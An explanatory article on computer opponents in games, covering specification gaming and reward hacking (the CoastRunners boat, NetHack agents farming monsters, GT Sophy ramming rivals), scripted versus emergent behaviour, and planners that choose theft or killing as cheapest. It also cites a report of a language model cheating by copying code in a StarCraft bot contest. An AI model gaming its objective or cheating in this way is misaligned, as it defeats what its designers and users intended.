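# Why computer opponents in games pursue goals their designers did not intend, and how scripted behaviour differs from emergent behaviour

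## What is a computer opponent, and where do its goals come from?

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by the AI company OpenAI, describes a program that the company trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners for points. The boat circled in a lagoon instead of finishing the course, knocking over the same three targets whenever they reappeared. This earned it about 20 percent more points than human players get.

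A computer opponent is a program that plays against a person or another program in a game. As early as 1951, Christopher Strachey wrote one for draughts and Dietrich Prinz wrote one for chess, both on the University of Manchester's Ferranti Mark 1. Arcade games of the 1970s had enemies that moved in stored patterns, and Pac-Man (1980) gave each ghost a different way of choosing where to go. The term now also covers rival rulers in strategy games, soldiers in shooters, and the agents that laboratories train to beat champions at Go. Language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text, can be opponents too. They can play a game by reading a description of it and writing commands.

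A computer opponent's goal is whatever somebody built or trained it to score well on. The word does not imply that the opponent wants or feels anything. Players easily forget this, and game makers rely on them forgetting it. Dill (2013), in *What is Game AI?*, notes that players often explain a character's behaviour in ways far more complex than anything in the code. Dill saw this happen with the strategy game Kohan 2, where every 30 seconds or so the computer players got a random chance to explore a spot where the program already knew there was something good. Reviewers missed this cheat and another like it, and they praised the computer players for intelligence when the behaviour was often a side effect of the cheating.

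### An enjoyable opponent or a winning one

Dill argues that everything a computer opponent does in a commercial game should serve the player's experience. On this view, the opponent should not aim to maximise its chances of success, which is how textbooks commonly describe an intelligent agent. Dill's example is the original Warcraft (1994), which waited a fixed time and then created attackers just outside the player's field of view. It kept creating them until the player's defences were nearly overwhelmed. An opponent built to win would have continued, but Warcraft stopped so that the player could defeat the remaining attackers and win.

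In *Should the Monster Play Fair?*, a study of how players received the horror game Alien: Isolation, Švelch takes from the researchers Georgios Yannakakis and Julian Togelius a similar distinction between playing to win and playing to provide an experience. Wetzel and Anderson observe in *What You See Is Not What You Get* that many game developers, like university researchers, try to make the "winningest" opponent they can, although the person buying the game just wants to have fun. Some games need a bit of both. In Designer Notes' *Playing to Lose*, a reconstruction of a 2008 talk, the designer Soren Johnson separates "good" AI from "fun" AI and places the Civilization series, in which players build rival empires, somewhere between them.

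Research agents usually have the simpler aim of a win or a high score, because a number lets researchers compare one learning method with another. An exploit may even be welcome in such a test. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) point out in *Specification gaming* that finding a loophole shows that the learning algorithm works, so it hardly matters whether the agent used one to get its score. It matters a good deal when people have to play against the agent. Sony AI faced this problem when it added GT Sophy, a driving agent that had outraced top players of Gran Turismo, to the commercial game. It trained the agent further for sportsmanship and temperament so that players of all levels would enjoy the race.

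### Four ways to give an opponent a goal

Suppose a designer wants a guard in a castle game to protect a gate. The most direct method is to write rules for the guard's actions: it stands by the gate, attacks if the player comes within ten paces, and walks back if the player retreats beyond thirty. Programmers often arrange such rules as a finite-state machine, a set of states (standing, attacking, returning) with conditions for switching between them. The program contains these rules but not the goal of protecting the gate, which only the designer has in mind. The guard therefore does nothing when a player with a bow shoots it from eleven paces, because no rule covers that case.

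In *Three States and a Plan*, an account of the shooter F.E.A.R., Orkin (2006) says that a state machine specifies exactly how a character behaves in every situation. Problems arise in situations, or combinations of situations, that nobody thought about. In No One Lives Forever 2, an earlier game from the same studio, each of a character's goals had its own state machine and shared no information with the other goals. When a player shot a man working at a desk, the man finished his work, stood up and pushed in his chair before falling down dead.

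For F.E.A.R., the studio switched to a method in which the designer wrote goals and a list of available actions, and a program called a planner searched for a sequence of actions that would achieve a given goal. Each action has preconditions and effects. For example, firing a gun requires a loaded gun and removes a threat. Orkin describes giving the same two goals, Patrol and KillEnemy, to three kinds of character in the same level. A soldier walked through the warehouse and opened fire on seeing the player. An assassin crept about while invisible, clung to a wall, then jumped down and attacked with its fists. A rat patrolled but never attacked, because none of its actions could kill an enemy.

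Our gate guard would get a goal such as "no enemy within ten paces of the gate", and could meet it by fighting, raising an alarm or dropping the portcullis, even with the castle's own patrol still outside. Many strategy games use a related method, in which the opponent computes a number called a utility score for each possible action and takes the action with the highest score. Dill mentions that a developer working this way can no longer simply change what a character does, and has to think through how each adjustment will alter its decisions.

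In reinforcement learning, the guard learns its behaviour instead of following a designer's script. It plays many thousands of rounds, receives a numerical reward for certain results, and gradually acquires a policy, which is a rule (often a neural network) that turns its observations into actions. Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy Five Years On* describes how GT Sophy learned from its own driving, with no human demonstrations. The agent's reward balanced progress round the track, collision avoidance, smooth steering and racing etiquette.

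Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* describes a test just over a week before the agent's first event against leading human drivers. The agents rammed opponents out of the way and blocked them so aggressively that the testers expected officials to disqualify them. The reward only partly explained this behaviour. According to Sony AI, how an agent learns to compete also depends on its skill at dealing with opponents and on which opponents it meets in training. A guard that earns a point for every intruder it stops might learn to leave the gate ajar, since a shut gate attracts fewer intruders. If a guard trains only against intruders who charge head-on, it may fail to stop one who climbs the wall.

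The newest method is to give a language model its goal in words, such as "protect the gate". In *TextCraft* (2026), a strategy game on a 32-by-32 grid, models receive the rules and the goal of destroying the opposing command centres, but no strategic hints. The game also includes four scripted opponents, named Random, Economy, Rush and Defensive, so that models following English instructions can play against programs following a programmer's rules.

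An instruction can be short because the model already has a great deal of knowledge with which to interpret it. A model told to "protect the gate" would probably let the castle's own patrol through without a rule saying so. But the instruction leaves open whether to chase a fleeing thief, whether to warn before killing, and what to do if the castle behind the gate is on fire. Earlier training has also shaped the model that receives the instruction. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour, describes how developers train such models first on internet text and then, for skills like mathematics and coding, with reinforcement learning.

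Real opponents often mix these methods. In F.E.A.R., a state machine with only three states handles movement and animation beneath the planner. For Gran Turismo, Sony's specialists spent many hours writing reward functions by hand. GTPlanet's *ChatGPT Could Teach the Next Gran Turismo Sophy How to Race* (2026) reports on research that gives this job to a language model. The model turns a request in words into a reward function, which then shapes how the opponent drives, and some of the request's meaning can be lost at either step.

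### Intended goals, specified goals and proxies

The intended goal is what the designer wants the guard to do or achieve, whether or not anyone has written it down. The specified goal is the one set by the guard's rules, scores, reward or instruction. Between the two there is usually a proxy, something measurable such as points, land or intruders stopped, which replaces the intended goal because that goal is hard to measure or reach.

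NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, shows why designers accept proxies. A player wins by descending to the bottom of the dungeon, taking an amulet and carrying it back to the surface. A program can easily check for a win, but a learning agent would win so rarely that it would have almost no reward to learn from. Researchers therefore commonly train agents on the game's score, which also counts killing monsters, collecting gold and going down a level. Dharna and colleagues report that many of the high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed on the early levels and killed monsters over and over instead of progressing towards the amulet.

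Dharna and colleagues connect this with Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Let V be how well a way of playing serves the intended goal, and U its score on the proxy. A designer picks U because it rises with V in the kinds of play that people have seen. Training then searches everything the game permits for the way of playing with the highest U. That includes a lot of play that nobody has seen, and nothing in the search keeps V high. The proxy can still work, and OpenAI says that its own "imperfect but easily measured proxies" often do.

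Commercial designers face a worse version of this problem because their goal is to create an experience. Dill asks how anyone would write a function to maximise fun, or "cool attitude". Warcraft's waves can be read as a rough answer that uses near-defeat as a proxy for excitement. The proxy worked as long as players did not notice it, because the same battle feels different to a player who has worked out that the attackers always stop in time.

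Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. When the specification is a reward, this is usually called reward hacking, though Dharna and colleagues treat the two names as synonyms. Krakovna and colleagues count the training environment as part of the specification, along with the scoring rule, because designers also make unstated assumptions about the game world. If our guard discovers a spot inside the castle wall where no arrow can hit it, the fault may lie in the map rather than the scoring rule.

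Whether a surprising move counts as specification gaming depends on what the designer intended, which often nobody wrote down. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a mistake but that helped win the game. The program's specified goal was to win, and its makers wanted it to win, so this was a good move rather than an exploit. Krakovna and colleagues place such moves on the same spectrum as exploits and concede that they have no objective way to tell them apart.

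### Four causes of odd play

In July 2026 Firaxis, the studio behind Civilization, released a small patch for Civilization VII because computer opponents "were not declaring war as often as intended", according to CivFanatics' *Civilization VII previews Yi Sun-sin ahead of Brush & Blade Part II* (2026). A player who sees a peaceful neighbour cannot tell whether the designers intended it. Such odd behaviour can come from a programming bug, weak play, specification gaming, or a design choice that the player misreads.

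A programming bug is code that does not do what its author meant it to do. In Civilization VI, some lines that set the computer leaders' default priorities misspelled "yield" as "yeild". Kotaku explained that the misspelled lines had no effect, which left some leaders obsessed with religion. A player then ran two automated games of 151 turns from the same start, one with the spelling corrected, and the leaders in the corrected game produced less faith and more buildings and science. PC Gamer's *A typo in a Civilization 6 data file* reproduced the effect, and PC Gamer's *All this time, Aliens* later noted that Firaxis had confirmed the error. Other faults are harder to classify. After a later balance patch, the same game's leaders pursued science and nothing else, which PCGamesN's *Civilization 6's AI has been going mad for science* traces to a few lines of code. If a program correctly applies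 a badly chosen number, the fault could be called either a bug or a bad specification.

Weak play means pursuing the right goal badly. The language models in *CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) had been given the right goal and a written playbook for Civilization VI, and they won 3 of 23 games. The playbook advised them to check every 20 turns how close each rival was to victory. They checked every 30 to 75 turns, and in 8 of 20 defeats that they could have seen coming, they had not checked at all during the last 20 turns. *CivBench* describes this as a deviation from instructions, not a lack of ability, but does not show that more checking would have won games.

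The CoastRunners boat is the standard example of specification gaming. Unlike weak play, which improves with skill, specification gaming can get worse as the opponent becomes more capable. Krakovna and colleagues argue that a strong algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a weaker one would miss.

Designers put other oddities there on purpose. Johnson, in Designer Notes' *GD Column 7* (2009), defends some hidden bonuses for computer players as necessary for a proper challenge, but warns that players who suspect cheating will treat them as cheating. In Alien: Isolation, a hidden component called the Director measures how threatened the player has been. If the level stays low for too long, the Director gives the monster the player's rough location. Some of the players in Švelch's study thought this unfair because they expected the creature to hunt with its own senses. The game came out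 in October 2014 and the studio's lead AI programmer explained the Director in July 2016, so for nearly two years players had to argue the point from the monster's behaviour alone.

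## What is the difference between scripted and emergent behaviour?

Behaviour is scripted if a person wrote out its triggers and actions in advance, and emergent if it arises from interacting rules, planning or learning without anyone having written it out. The players who argued about the monster in Alien: Isolation wanted to know which kind they had seen. The castle guard can show both, often within the same minute.

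### A guard with three states

Besides its states, a finite-state machine has a set of inputs, a set of outputs and a transition function. The function takes the current state and an input, and gives the next state and the outputs. Sweetser and Wiles (2005), in *Scripting Versus Emergence*, use this definition and call such machines by far the most popular technique in the games of their time. A simple guard might have three states:

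- **Patrol:** walk up and down in front of the gate. If the player comes within 10 paces of the guard, switch to Chase.
- **Chase:** run at the player and strike when close enough. If the guard is more than 20 paces from the gate, switch to Return.
- **Return:** walk back to the gate. If the player is within 10 paces of the guard, switch to Chase. At the gate, switch to Patrol.

This works if the player keeps running away. The guard gives up at 21 paces from the gate and walks home. But suppose the player stops 25 paces from the gate. The guard runs out to 21 paces and switches to Return. It takes one step back, which puts it 20 paces from the gate and 5 from the player, so it switches to Chase. It takes one step forward and switches to Return again. This repeats for as long as the player stays there. A player with a bow can shoot the guard safely, because the guard, armed with a sword, never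 gets closer than 4 paces.

The designer could delete the rule that lets a returning guard resume the chase, but then a player could follow the guard home and attack it from behind. A better fix is to use different distances for stopping and restarting, so that a returning guard resumes the chase only if the player comes within 15 paces of the gate. Engineers call such a gap hysteresis. Thermostats also use one to keep the heating from repeatedly switching on and off.

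State machines also become hard to maintain as they grow. Three states allow 6 transitions between them, and ten states allow 90. One alternative is the behaviour tree, which spread through the industry after Bungie used it in Halo 2 (2004). The tips of the tree are conditions and actions, each of which succeeds, fails or is still running. Two kinds of branching point connect them. A sequence goes through its branches in order and stops at the first failure, while a selector tries its branches in order and stops at the first one that does not fail. Our guard's tree could be a selector with three branches:

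1. Is the player within 10 paces, and is the guard within 20 paces of the gate? Then chase.
2. Is the guard away from its patrol route? Then walk back.
3. Otherwise, patrol.

The program starts from the top of this list at every check. To make a wounded guard flee, the designer can add one branch at the top instead of writing transitions to and from every other state. The guard still dithers with the tree, though. At 21 paces from the gate the chase branch fails and the guard steps back, and at 20 paces the branch works again.

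Every line in both versions is a script. Yet no line tells the guard to shuffle back and forth in front of an archer.

### Three rules that make a flock

The best-known example of emergence in computer graphics was deliberate. Craig Reynolds wanted to animate a flock of birds without drawing a path for each one. In *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, Reynolds (1987) argued that writing each path by hand would be tedious and that an animator could hardly keep the birds from colliding in every frame. Changing the flock's course halfway through would mean editing all the paths again.

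Reynolds instead gave each simulated bird, or "boid", the same three rules, in decreasing order of priority:

1. Avoid collisions with nearby flockmates.
2. Try to match their speed and heading.
3. Try to stay close to them.

Suppose a boid has one neighbour very close on its left and several others above it, all flying north. The boid steers right to avoid the close one, turns north to match the group's average heading, and climbs towards the neighbours' average position. Its neighbours respond to their own neighbours in the same way, so each boid's movement changes how the others steer. Together they move as a flock, although no rule sets its shape or route and no boid leads it.

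Reynolds admitted that the simulation's success was hard to measure objectively. The simulation matched some statistics that zoologists had reported for real flocks, and many viewers immediately recognised it as a flock.

Game makers soon used the method for opponents. Sweetser and Wiles list Half-Life, Unreal and Theme Hospital among the games with flocking, and say that it can make an attack by a group of monsters or marines look coordinated. A player may well suspect that the group is following a plan. Reynolds noted that real flocks also give a strong impression of central control, though all the evidence suggests that each bird acts only on what it perceives around it.

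### Unwritten and unforeseen

People call behaviour "emergent" when it is unwritten, meaning that nobody specified it at the level at which we observe it, or when it is unforeseen, meaning that the designer did not expect it. Sweetser and Wiles use both senses, describing emergent behaviour as simple rules interacting to produce something nobody specifically programmed, and emergent gameplay as a consequence that the development team did not predict. Their example of emergent gameplay comes from Deus Ex, where players stuck explosive mines to walls and climbed them like a ladder to get off the map.

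The mine ladder was both unwritten and unforeseen, which makes the two senses easy to confuse. The flock was also unwritten, but Reynolds foresaw it because he chose the rules to produce one. The details still surprised him. He said the surprises were charming until deadlines approached, and complained that "these darn boids seem to have a mind of their own!"

A designer can also script a behaviour without foreseeing every situation in which it will occur. The guard in the previous section stood at its post while an archer shot it from eleven paces because its rules kept it there, and the designer had not thought about archers.

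For computer opponents, "unwritten" is the more useful sense of "emergent", because anyone with the code can check whether somebody wrote a behaviour, while what the designers expected depends on whom one asks and when. Suppose a tester reports the dithering guard and the studio, short of time, releases the game anyway. The designers now expect the behaviour, so it is no longer emergent in the "unforeseen" sense, although the code has not changed. Expecting the behaviour also doesn't mean that they want it.

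The "unwritten" sense is also imprecise, because it depends on how closely we look. Nobody wrote out the guard's whole evening of patrols and chases, but few people would call an ordinary evening emergent. Sweetser and Wiles treat scripting and emergence as two ends of a continuum, which seems right. The guard's patrol follows almost directly from the line of script that specifies it, while the flock's movement is much further removed from its three rules.

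### What developers and players get from each

Sweetser and Wiles, writing about whole game worlds, use a bullet hitting a window as one of their examples. In a heavily scripted game, the gun's code lists everything the gun can break, so a window missing from the list doesn't break. In a game built for emergence, the bullet has properties such as damage or heat, and a general rule determines how they affect glass. The gun then breaks every window, including ones a designer adds later. Similarly, a scripted guard might hide only behind the barrels a designer had marked, while a guard with a general rule could hide behind anything solid.

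The comparison covers five issues for developers and three for players:

| Issue | Scripted | Emergent |
|---|---|---|
| Design and testing | Developers set up and test each interaction by hand | More planning and tuning at first, less work for each new object |
| Changes and additions | One change can mean revisiting many separate objects | A change to a type of object applies to every copy |
| Creative control | Full control over story and pace | Harder to stage a particular scene |
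| Uncertainty | No unplanned events, but inconsistencies need much testing | The game may behave in ways nobody anticipated, some of them harmful |
| Feedback to players | Easy, because developers know what players will do | Harder, and players need more of it |
| Consistency and immersion | Some windows break and others do not | The same rules hold everywhere |
| Ease of learning | Players must learn what the designers allowed | Players can use what they know of the real world |
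| Freedom of expression | Players pick from a few prepared solutions | Players can invent their own |

Sweetser and Wiles did not measure any of this. Their comparison relies heavily on talks and articles by two designers, Doug Church and Harvey Smith, and Smith had worked on Deus Ex and favoured emergence. The weakest entry is the one on uncertainty, where they state that nothing happens in a scripted game that the developer did not intend or plan. That can be true of a scene that plays the same way each time, but not of a guard who has to react to a player, as the archer at eleven paces shows.

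They recommend mixing scripted and emergent behaviour, with a fixed story and fixed objectives as boundaries and free interaction inside them. F.E.A.R. mixes the two differently, in that a designer writes the soldiers' goals and the soldiers plan their own route to them.

### Situations the script's author did not foresee

A script fails in unforeseen situations partly because there are so many of them. If a guard's behaviour should depend on 20 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the gate is open, whether the player has a bow and whether a comrade is wounded, those facts can combine in 1,048,576 ways. The designer has to cover them with a few dozen rules and thinks mainly of the common combinations, while players have months to find the others.

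In *Online Adaptation of Game Opponent AI in Simulation and in Practice*, Spronck, Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Postma describe two problems with scripts in role-playing games, where a character may have hundreds or thousands of choices each turn. Long scripts are likely to contain weaknesses that players can exploit. Scripts also stay the same after release unless the studio patches them, so they cannot respond to new tactics or adjust to the player's skill, and a trick that works once will probably keep working.

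Dynamic scripting keeps the written rules but lets the program learn which ones to use. Each type of opponent has its own set of rules, such as "cast the strongest damaging spell available at the weakest enemy". Every rule starts with a weight of 100. Before a fight, the program randomly draws 5 of a fighter's 20 rules, or 10 of a wizard's 50. Rules with higher weights are more likely to be drawn, and priorities set by the designers largely determine the order of the drawn rules in the script.

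After the fight, the program gives each character a fitness score F between 0 and 1. Victory for the character's side counts most, followed by the character's own survival, and then by its comrades' health and the damage done to the enemy. The break-even point is 0.3, and the weights of the rules that the character actually used change as follows:

- If F is below 0.3, the new weight is the old weight − 30 × (0.3 − F) / 0.3, with a minimum of 0.
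- If F is 0.3 or more, the new weight is the old weight + 100 × (F − 0.3) / 0.7, with a maximum of 2,000.

A score of 0.65 raises a rule's weight from 100 to 150, and a score of 0.15 lowers it to 85. The program then adjusts the weights across the stock of rules to keep their total constant, so one rule's success makes others less likely to appear.

The result is partly scripted and partly emergent. A person wrote every rule behind a fighter's individual actions, and a designer can read any finished script. But the fighter's overall way of fighting comes partly from learning. There are 15,504 ways to choose 5 rules from 20, and nobody wrote the tactics that each combination produces.

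Spronck and colleagues first tested the method in a simulation modelled on the Baldur's Gate games, with two fighters and two wizards on each side. The learning side faced seven fixed or changing tactics. It counted as having overtaken a tactic once its average fitness over the last ten fights had stayed above its opponent's for at least ten fights in a row. The median number of fights needed ranged from 11 to 54 across the tactics. It was 50 against the tactic closest to a human player's, which was to keep doing the same thing until it lost and then switch.

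Some runs took far longer, and one needed 1,784 fights. In these runs, the researchers found high weights on rules for undesirable behaviour. They supposed that a bad rule had been used in a lucky early win and was then hard to unlearn. The designers had written the bad behaviour as an option, and the learning process made the computer opponent choose it regularly.

The researchers also built the method into a module for the commercial game Neverwinter Nights (2002), where the learning side took a median of 27 fights to overtake the game's own opponents. Neither test involved human players, and 27 is a lot of fights for one person to play against similar groups. Spronck and colleagues suggested training the rules before release, so that the game would need to learn only a player's unusual tactics.

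They also admitted that commercial developers would not accept their fitness score as it stood, because it trained opponents to win. They proposed giving more weight to damage and the length of the fight, and perhaps even penalising an opponent for winning.

### Hand-written bots in the StarCraft contests

A scripted opponent can still play well. Since 2010, programmers have entered bots (programs that play without human help) in an annual StarCraft: Brood War contest at AIIDE, a conference on AI in games. In this strategy game, each side gathers resources, builds an army and sees only the parts of the map near its own forces. Scripted bots did well from the start. Gizmodo's *Can a Machine Beat a Human at StarCraft* describes an early contest in which a bot based on a finite-state machine won both categories for small, fixed armies by choosing better formations.

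The 2018 contest drew 27 bots. The winner was SAIDA, built by a team at Samsung. MIT Technology Review reported that its developers had hand-coded it to choose a strategy based on its opponent's approach. Facebook's entry came second and a Chinese group's came third, both using more modern machine-learning techniques. Samsung's researchers were also working on a reinforcement-learning version, but it was not ready in time.

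SAIDA did more than follow a fixed list of moves. According to TeamSAIDA, the developers' own page, the bot used scouts to collect information and time its attacks. Eight people began the project in January 2018. Strong human players were still better, and the contest's organiser, David Churchill, said of the top professionals, "We aren't even close."

A year later Samsung withdrew SAIDA. Churchill and Kelly (2019), who organised the contest, estimated in *2019 AIIDE Starcraft AI Competition Report and Results* that it would have come third, behind Locutus and PurpleWave. The developers of those two bots described them as mostly rule-based, with some learning about opponents or which strategy to choose. PurpleWave's developer hesitated to call its rules "hard-coded", because they were usually so flexible.

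In the same year, machine learning achieved much more in the sequel, StarCraft II, where DeepMind's AlphaStar became the first AI to reach the top rank, Grandmaster, as the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 recalls in *直接搬用他人代码，OpenAI GPT‑6 Astra在《星际争霸》AI对战中作弊被抓包* (2026). AlphaStar never played against the hand-written bots of the Brood War contest. Churchill and Kelly thought DeepMind's scale was impossible to match, noting that the company's losses in 2018 were about twice their university's entire budget.

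Hand-written bots kept improving in the contest. Stardust, whose author also wrote Locutus, won 1,291 of its 1,350 games in 2021, according to the official results from Memorial University of Newfoundland. AIIDE's *Call for StarCraft AI Competition* for 2026 still lists scripting first among the techniques the organisers hope to see.

Language models now write bots for the game as well. McPheeters (2026), in *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, gave each of nine models one hour to write a bot in C++ and practise with it. These bots also follow rules written in advance, but a program wrote the rules. The best ones, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, won 7 percent of their games against Stardust, PurpleWave and a third strong bot, BananaBrain. However, the models had only an hour, while people had been working on PurpleWave since at least 2017.

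## How can hand-written goals produce behaviour nobody wrote?

When a designer writes a character's goals instead of its actions, a program has to choose the actions. Commercial games mostly do this with utility scores, which rank single actions, or with a planner, which puts together a sequence of them. Neither method involves learning, and a designer can read every line of both, but they still produce a good deal of behaviour that nobody wrote.

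### Utility scoring

The Sims (2000) was one of the first games in which players could see utility scoring at work. Each simulated person, or Sim, has needs such as food, rest and company, and each object has a score for how well it meets them. The program combines the two, so a hungry Sim goes to the fridge and a tired Sim goes to bed.

Suppose our castle guard has two possible actions. Standing at the gate always scores 0.6. Eating scores the same as the guard's hunger, which is 0 after a meal and rises by 0.1 an hour to a maximum of 1. Shortly after the sixth hour, eating scores higher, so the guard leaves the gate unprotected and goes to the kitchen. This behaviour results from two scoring rules that each seemed reasonable separately, although the designer never wrote an instruction to abandon the gate.

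The designer might then halve the score for eating whenever the guard is alone. Now a lone guard never eats, because even at full hunger eating scores only 0.5. When two guards who had breakfast together are in each other's company, eating gets its full score for both. If the program scores both guards before either moves, they leave for the kitchen together.

Always taking the highest score also makes characters predictable, so some games choose actions at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely. For The Sims 3 (2009), Richard Evans adapted the Boltzmann distribution from physics. In its standard form, the probability of an action with score u is proportional to e^(u/T), where T is the temperature. If eating scores 0.8 and guarding 0.6, the guard eats 88 percent of the time at a temperature of 0.1, but only 55 percent of the time at a temperature of 1. Evans set a low temperature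 for happy Sims and a high one for unhappy Sims, which made the unhappy Sims more likely to choose low-scoring actions.

Scoring one action at a time doesn't help a hungry guard whose kitchen is empty. Buying flour doesn't itself relieve hunger, so it scores nothing unless the designer gives it its own score. A planner can instead find a sequence of actions that starts with buying flour and leads to bread.

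### Goal-oriented action planning

The planner in F.E.A.R. uses goal-oriented action planning. Orkin explains that this method is based on STRIPS, a problem solver developed at Stanford in 1970. The program describes the world as a list of facts, and a goal is a condition on some of those facts, such as "the target is dead". An action's preconditions and effects refer to facts in the same list, and each action has a cost.

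*Applying Goal-Oriented Action Planning to Games* (Orkin, 2003) gives the example of a character who has to kill an enemy but has no weapon. A mounted laser is nearby, but its generator is off. The planner searches backwards from the goal. Firing the laser would kill the enemy, but the laser needs power. Switching on the generator would supply power, but the character has to be standing next to it. The character can walk there straight away, so the search ends. The character then walks to the generator, turns it on, walks to the laser, activates it and fires. The developers only had to describe each action correctly and need not have thought of this combination.

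Each action has a numerical weight, and when several plans would work, the planner searches for the one with the lowest total. It uses A*, which many games use to find a route across a map, but here the places are states of the world and the steps between them are actions. A* always continues with the partial plan with the lowest value of f = g + h, where g is the total weight of the actions so far and h is an estimate of the weight still to be added. F.E.A.R. bases this estimate on the number of conditions the plan has not yet met.

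Designers express their preferences through the costs they assign to actions. In *Agent Architecture Considerations for Real-Time Planning in Games*, Orkin (2005) describes a soldier who can either shoot from the open or go to cover and shoot from there. If every action cost 1, the soldier would shoot from the open, because that takes one action instead of two. The studio wanted its soldiers to look intelligent, so it raised the cost of shooting from the open to 5. The plan with cover cost only 2, so the planner chose it. A soldier with no cover available still shoots from the open.

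### What F.E.A.R.'s soldiers planned

The soldiers also made a new plan when one failed. In one of Orkin's examples, a player holds a door shut with his body. A soldier tries to open it, fails, and kicks it. When that fails too, he dives through a window and attacks the player at close range. The program records each failure and leaves the blocked route out of the next search.

Some of the results surprised the studio. Orkin recalls that soldiers too far from a grenade to be hurt turned their heads to watch it land, which nobody had intended. The soldiers had a goal called EscapeDanger, but the distance ruled out the actions for running away and flinching. The next best candidate was an action for looking at the source of a noise. Like the other two, it was defined as setting the fact "a disturbance exists" to false.

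The developers liked this, and it made the soldiers seem more alert. Looking at a grenade doesn't help a soldier escape it, and the action counted only because the specified goal was to change a fact in the program's memory, which a glance could do. The difference between the specified goal and the intended one happened to improve the game.

Players were most impressed by the soldiers' teamwork, which was not the planner's work. Orkin describes a separate program that regularly grouped nearby soldiers into squads and gave each squad at most one order at a time. There were four kinds of order, which the studio had implemented in what Orkin calls a "more ad-hoc" way:

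- get to cover while one soldier keeps firing
- advance to cover nearer the enemy while one soldier keeps firing
- move in single file, with each soldier covering the one in front
- search an area in pairs

The planner then worked out how each soldier would carry out the order. A soldier could ignore the order if another goal, such as getting away from a grenade, had a higher priority.

The list did not include flanking, pincer attacks or retreats. Orkin admits that "we actually did not have any complex squad behaviors at all". Suppose a player's shots make a soldier's cover useless, and the squad program orders the soldier to the only other cover he knows of. If a wall is in the way, he may take a back route and come out at the player's side. This looks like flanking, although the soldier was only going to the nearest safe place. Two soldiers advancing to cover on either side of the player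 look like a pincer attack.

Nobody wrote these manoeuvres, but they were at least partly foreseen. Orkin says the level designers' job was to build spaces full of opportunities for the soldiers, including several entrances for flanking. The soldiers flanked partly because the designers had put doors where flanking was possible.

The dialogue made the soldiers seem to follow orders. The program chose their lines after it had decided what they would do, so the shouted orders had no effect on their actions. The last survivor of a squad would call for reinforcements, but the game had no way of sending any. Players met more enemies further on and assumed that these were the reinforcements. One player wrote on a forum that the soldiers "actually DO what they're told!" Orkin says in a later chapter, *Combat Dialogue in FEAR*, that game developers typically remember the game for its planner, while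 reviews and forum posts show that players remember the squads.

### A character who needs lumber

The developer Bram Stolk wrote an open-source planner based on Orkin's method. In *Emergent AI*, Stolk describes testing it in a small world with a shop and a forest, where the character's goal was to have lumber. Stolk expected the character to go to the shop, buy an axe, go to the forest, chop down a tree, drop the axe and pick up the lumber. Instead, the plan began with a trip to the forest, and Stolk thought there was a bug.

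The full plan was for the character to pick up firewood in the forest, sell it at the shop, buy an axe with the money, and then go back to chop down a tree. Stolk had forgotten to give the character any money, and the planner had worked around the mistake with actions that Stolk had written for other purposes. Stolk was as pleased as "a proud parent". When a reader suggested that the character might next sell firewood to buy lumber, Stolk agreed that it would have done so if the shop had sold any.

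Stolk got lumber by a route nobody wrote, and there was nothing wrong with the route. A small change to the world makes the same kind of search produce a bad one. Suppose the character has money this time, and also a neighbour with a pile of lumber:

| Action | Preconditions | Effects | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy an axe | Has money | Has an axe | 4 |
| Walk to the forest | None | Is in the forest | 3 |
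| Cut down a tree | Has an axe, is in the forest | Has lumber | 2 |
| Take the neighbour's lumber | Neighbour has lumber | Has lumber, neighbour has none | 2 |

The search starts from "has lumber", which two actions can achieve. Cutting down a tree costs 2 and leaves two conditions unmet, so f = 2 + 2 = 4. Taking the neighbour's lumber also costs 2, but its only precondition is already true, so f = 2 + 0 = 2. The planner picks the action with the lower f, which completes the plan. Buying an axe, walking and cutting would have cost 4 + 3 + 2 = 9. The character steals because theft has a lower total cost and neither the goal nor the costs include a penalty for it.

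If the designer raises the cost of taking the lumber to 10, the character chooses the honest plan, which costs 9. But if the price of an axe then rises from 4 to 6, the honest plan costs 11 and the character steals again. A cost of 1,000 would prevent theft after most price rises. The character would still steal when the shop has no axes, because theft is then the only plan that works, and the planner accepts the lowest-cost plan, however high that cost is. Raising the cost can therefore make theft a last resort, which may be what the designer wants, but it can't rule theft out.

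The designer could instead change the goal so that the character must have lumber and the neighbour must still have theirs. Taking the pile no longer meets the goal. However, the neighbour may also own an axe. If the game lets the character take it at a cost of 2, then stealing the axe, walking to the forest and cutting down a tree costs 7 in total, which is still less than 9.

A broader condition, "has stolen nothing", would rule out both thefts, provided somebody has marked both actions as stealing. But a character who has already stolen something can never meet the condition again, so the planner will find no way for it to get lumber, even honestly. The condition also applies only to this goal, so the character's goal of having food needs it too.

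Suppose a designer tries to prevent theft by adding a precondition that lumber can be taken only if it has no owner. A planner treats an unmet precondition as something to bring about. If the game has an action for killing people, at a cost of 3, and a dead person owns nothing, then the planner can meet the precondition by having the character kill the neighbour before taking the lumber, for a total cost of 5.

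Orkin's planner can avoid this. Besides ordinary preconditions, an action can have "context preconditions", which the planner checks but never tries to make true. If ownership is a context precondition, the planner won't include killing the neighbour in a plan to get the lumber. It also won't include buying the lumber from the neighbour, unless the designer adds a separate action for that. The neighbour's axe needs its own check too.

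The designer could also remove theft from the character's list of actions, much as the rat in F.E.A.R. had no way to attack. This is the most reliable fix for an honest villager, but the designer then needs a separate list for any character who is supposed to be a thief.

Stolk's instructions for the planner, *General Purpose GOAP*, describe a similar case, in which a soldier has a gun, a bomb and seven possible actions, each with a cost of 1. The only goal is that the enemy is not alive. To shoot the enemy, the soldier would have to scout, load, aim and shoot, at a total cost of 4. The planner instead has the soldier scout, approach and detonate the bomb, which has a total cost of 3 but also kills the soldier.

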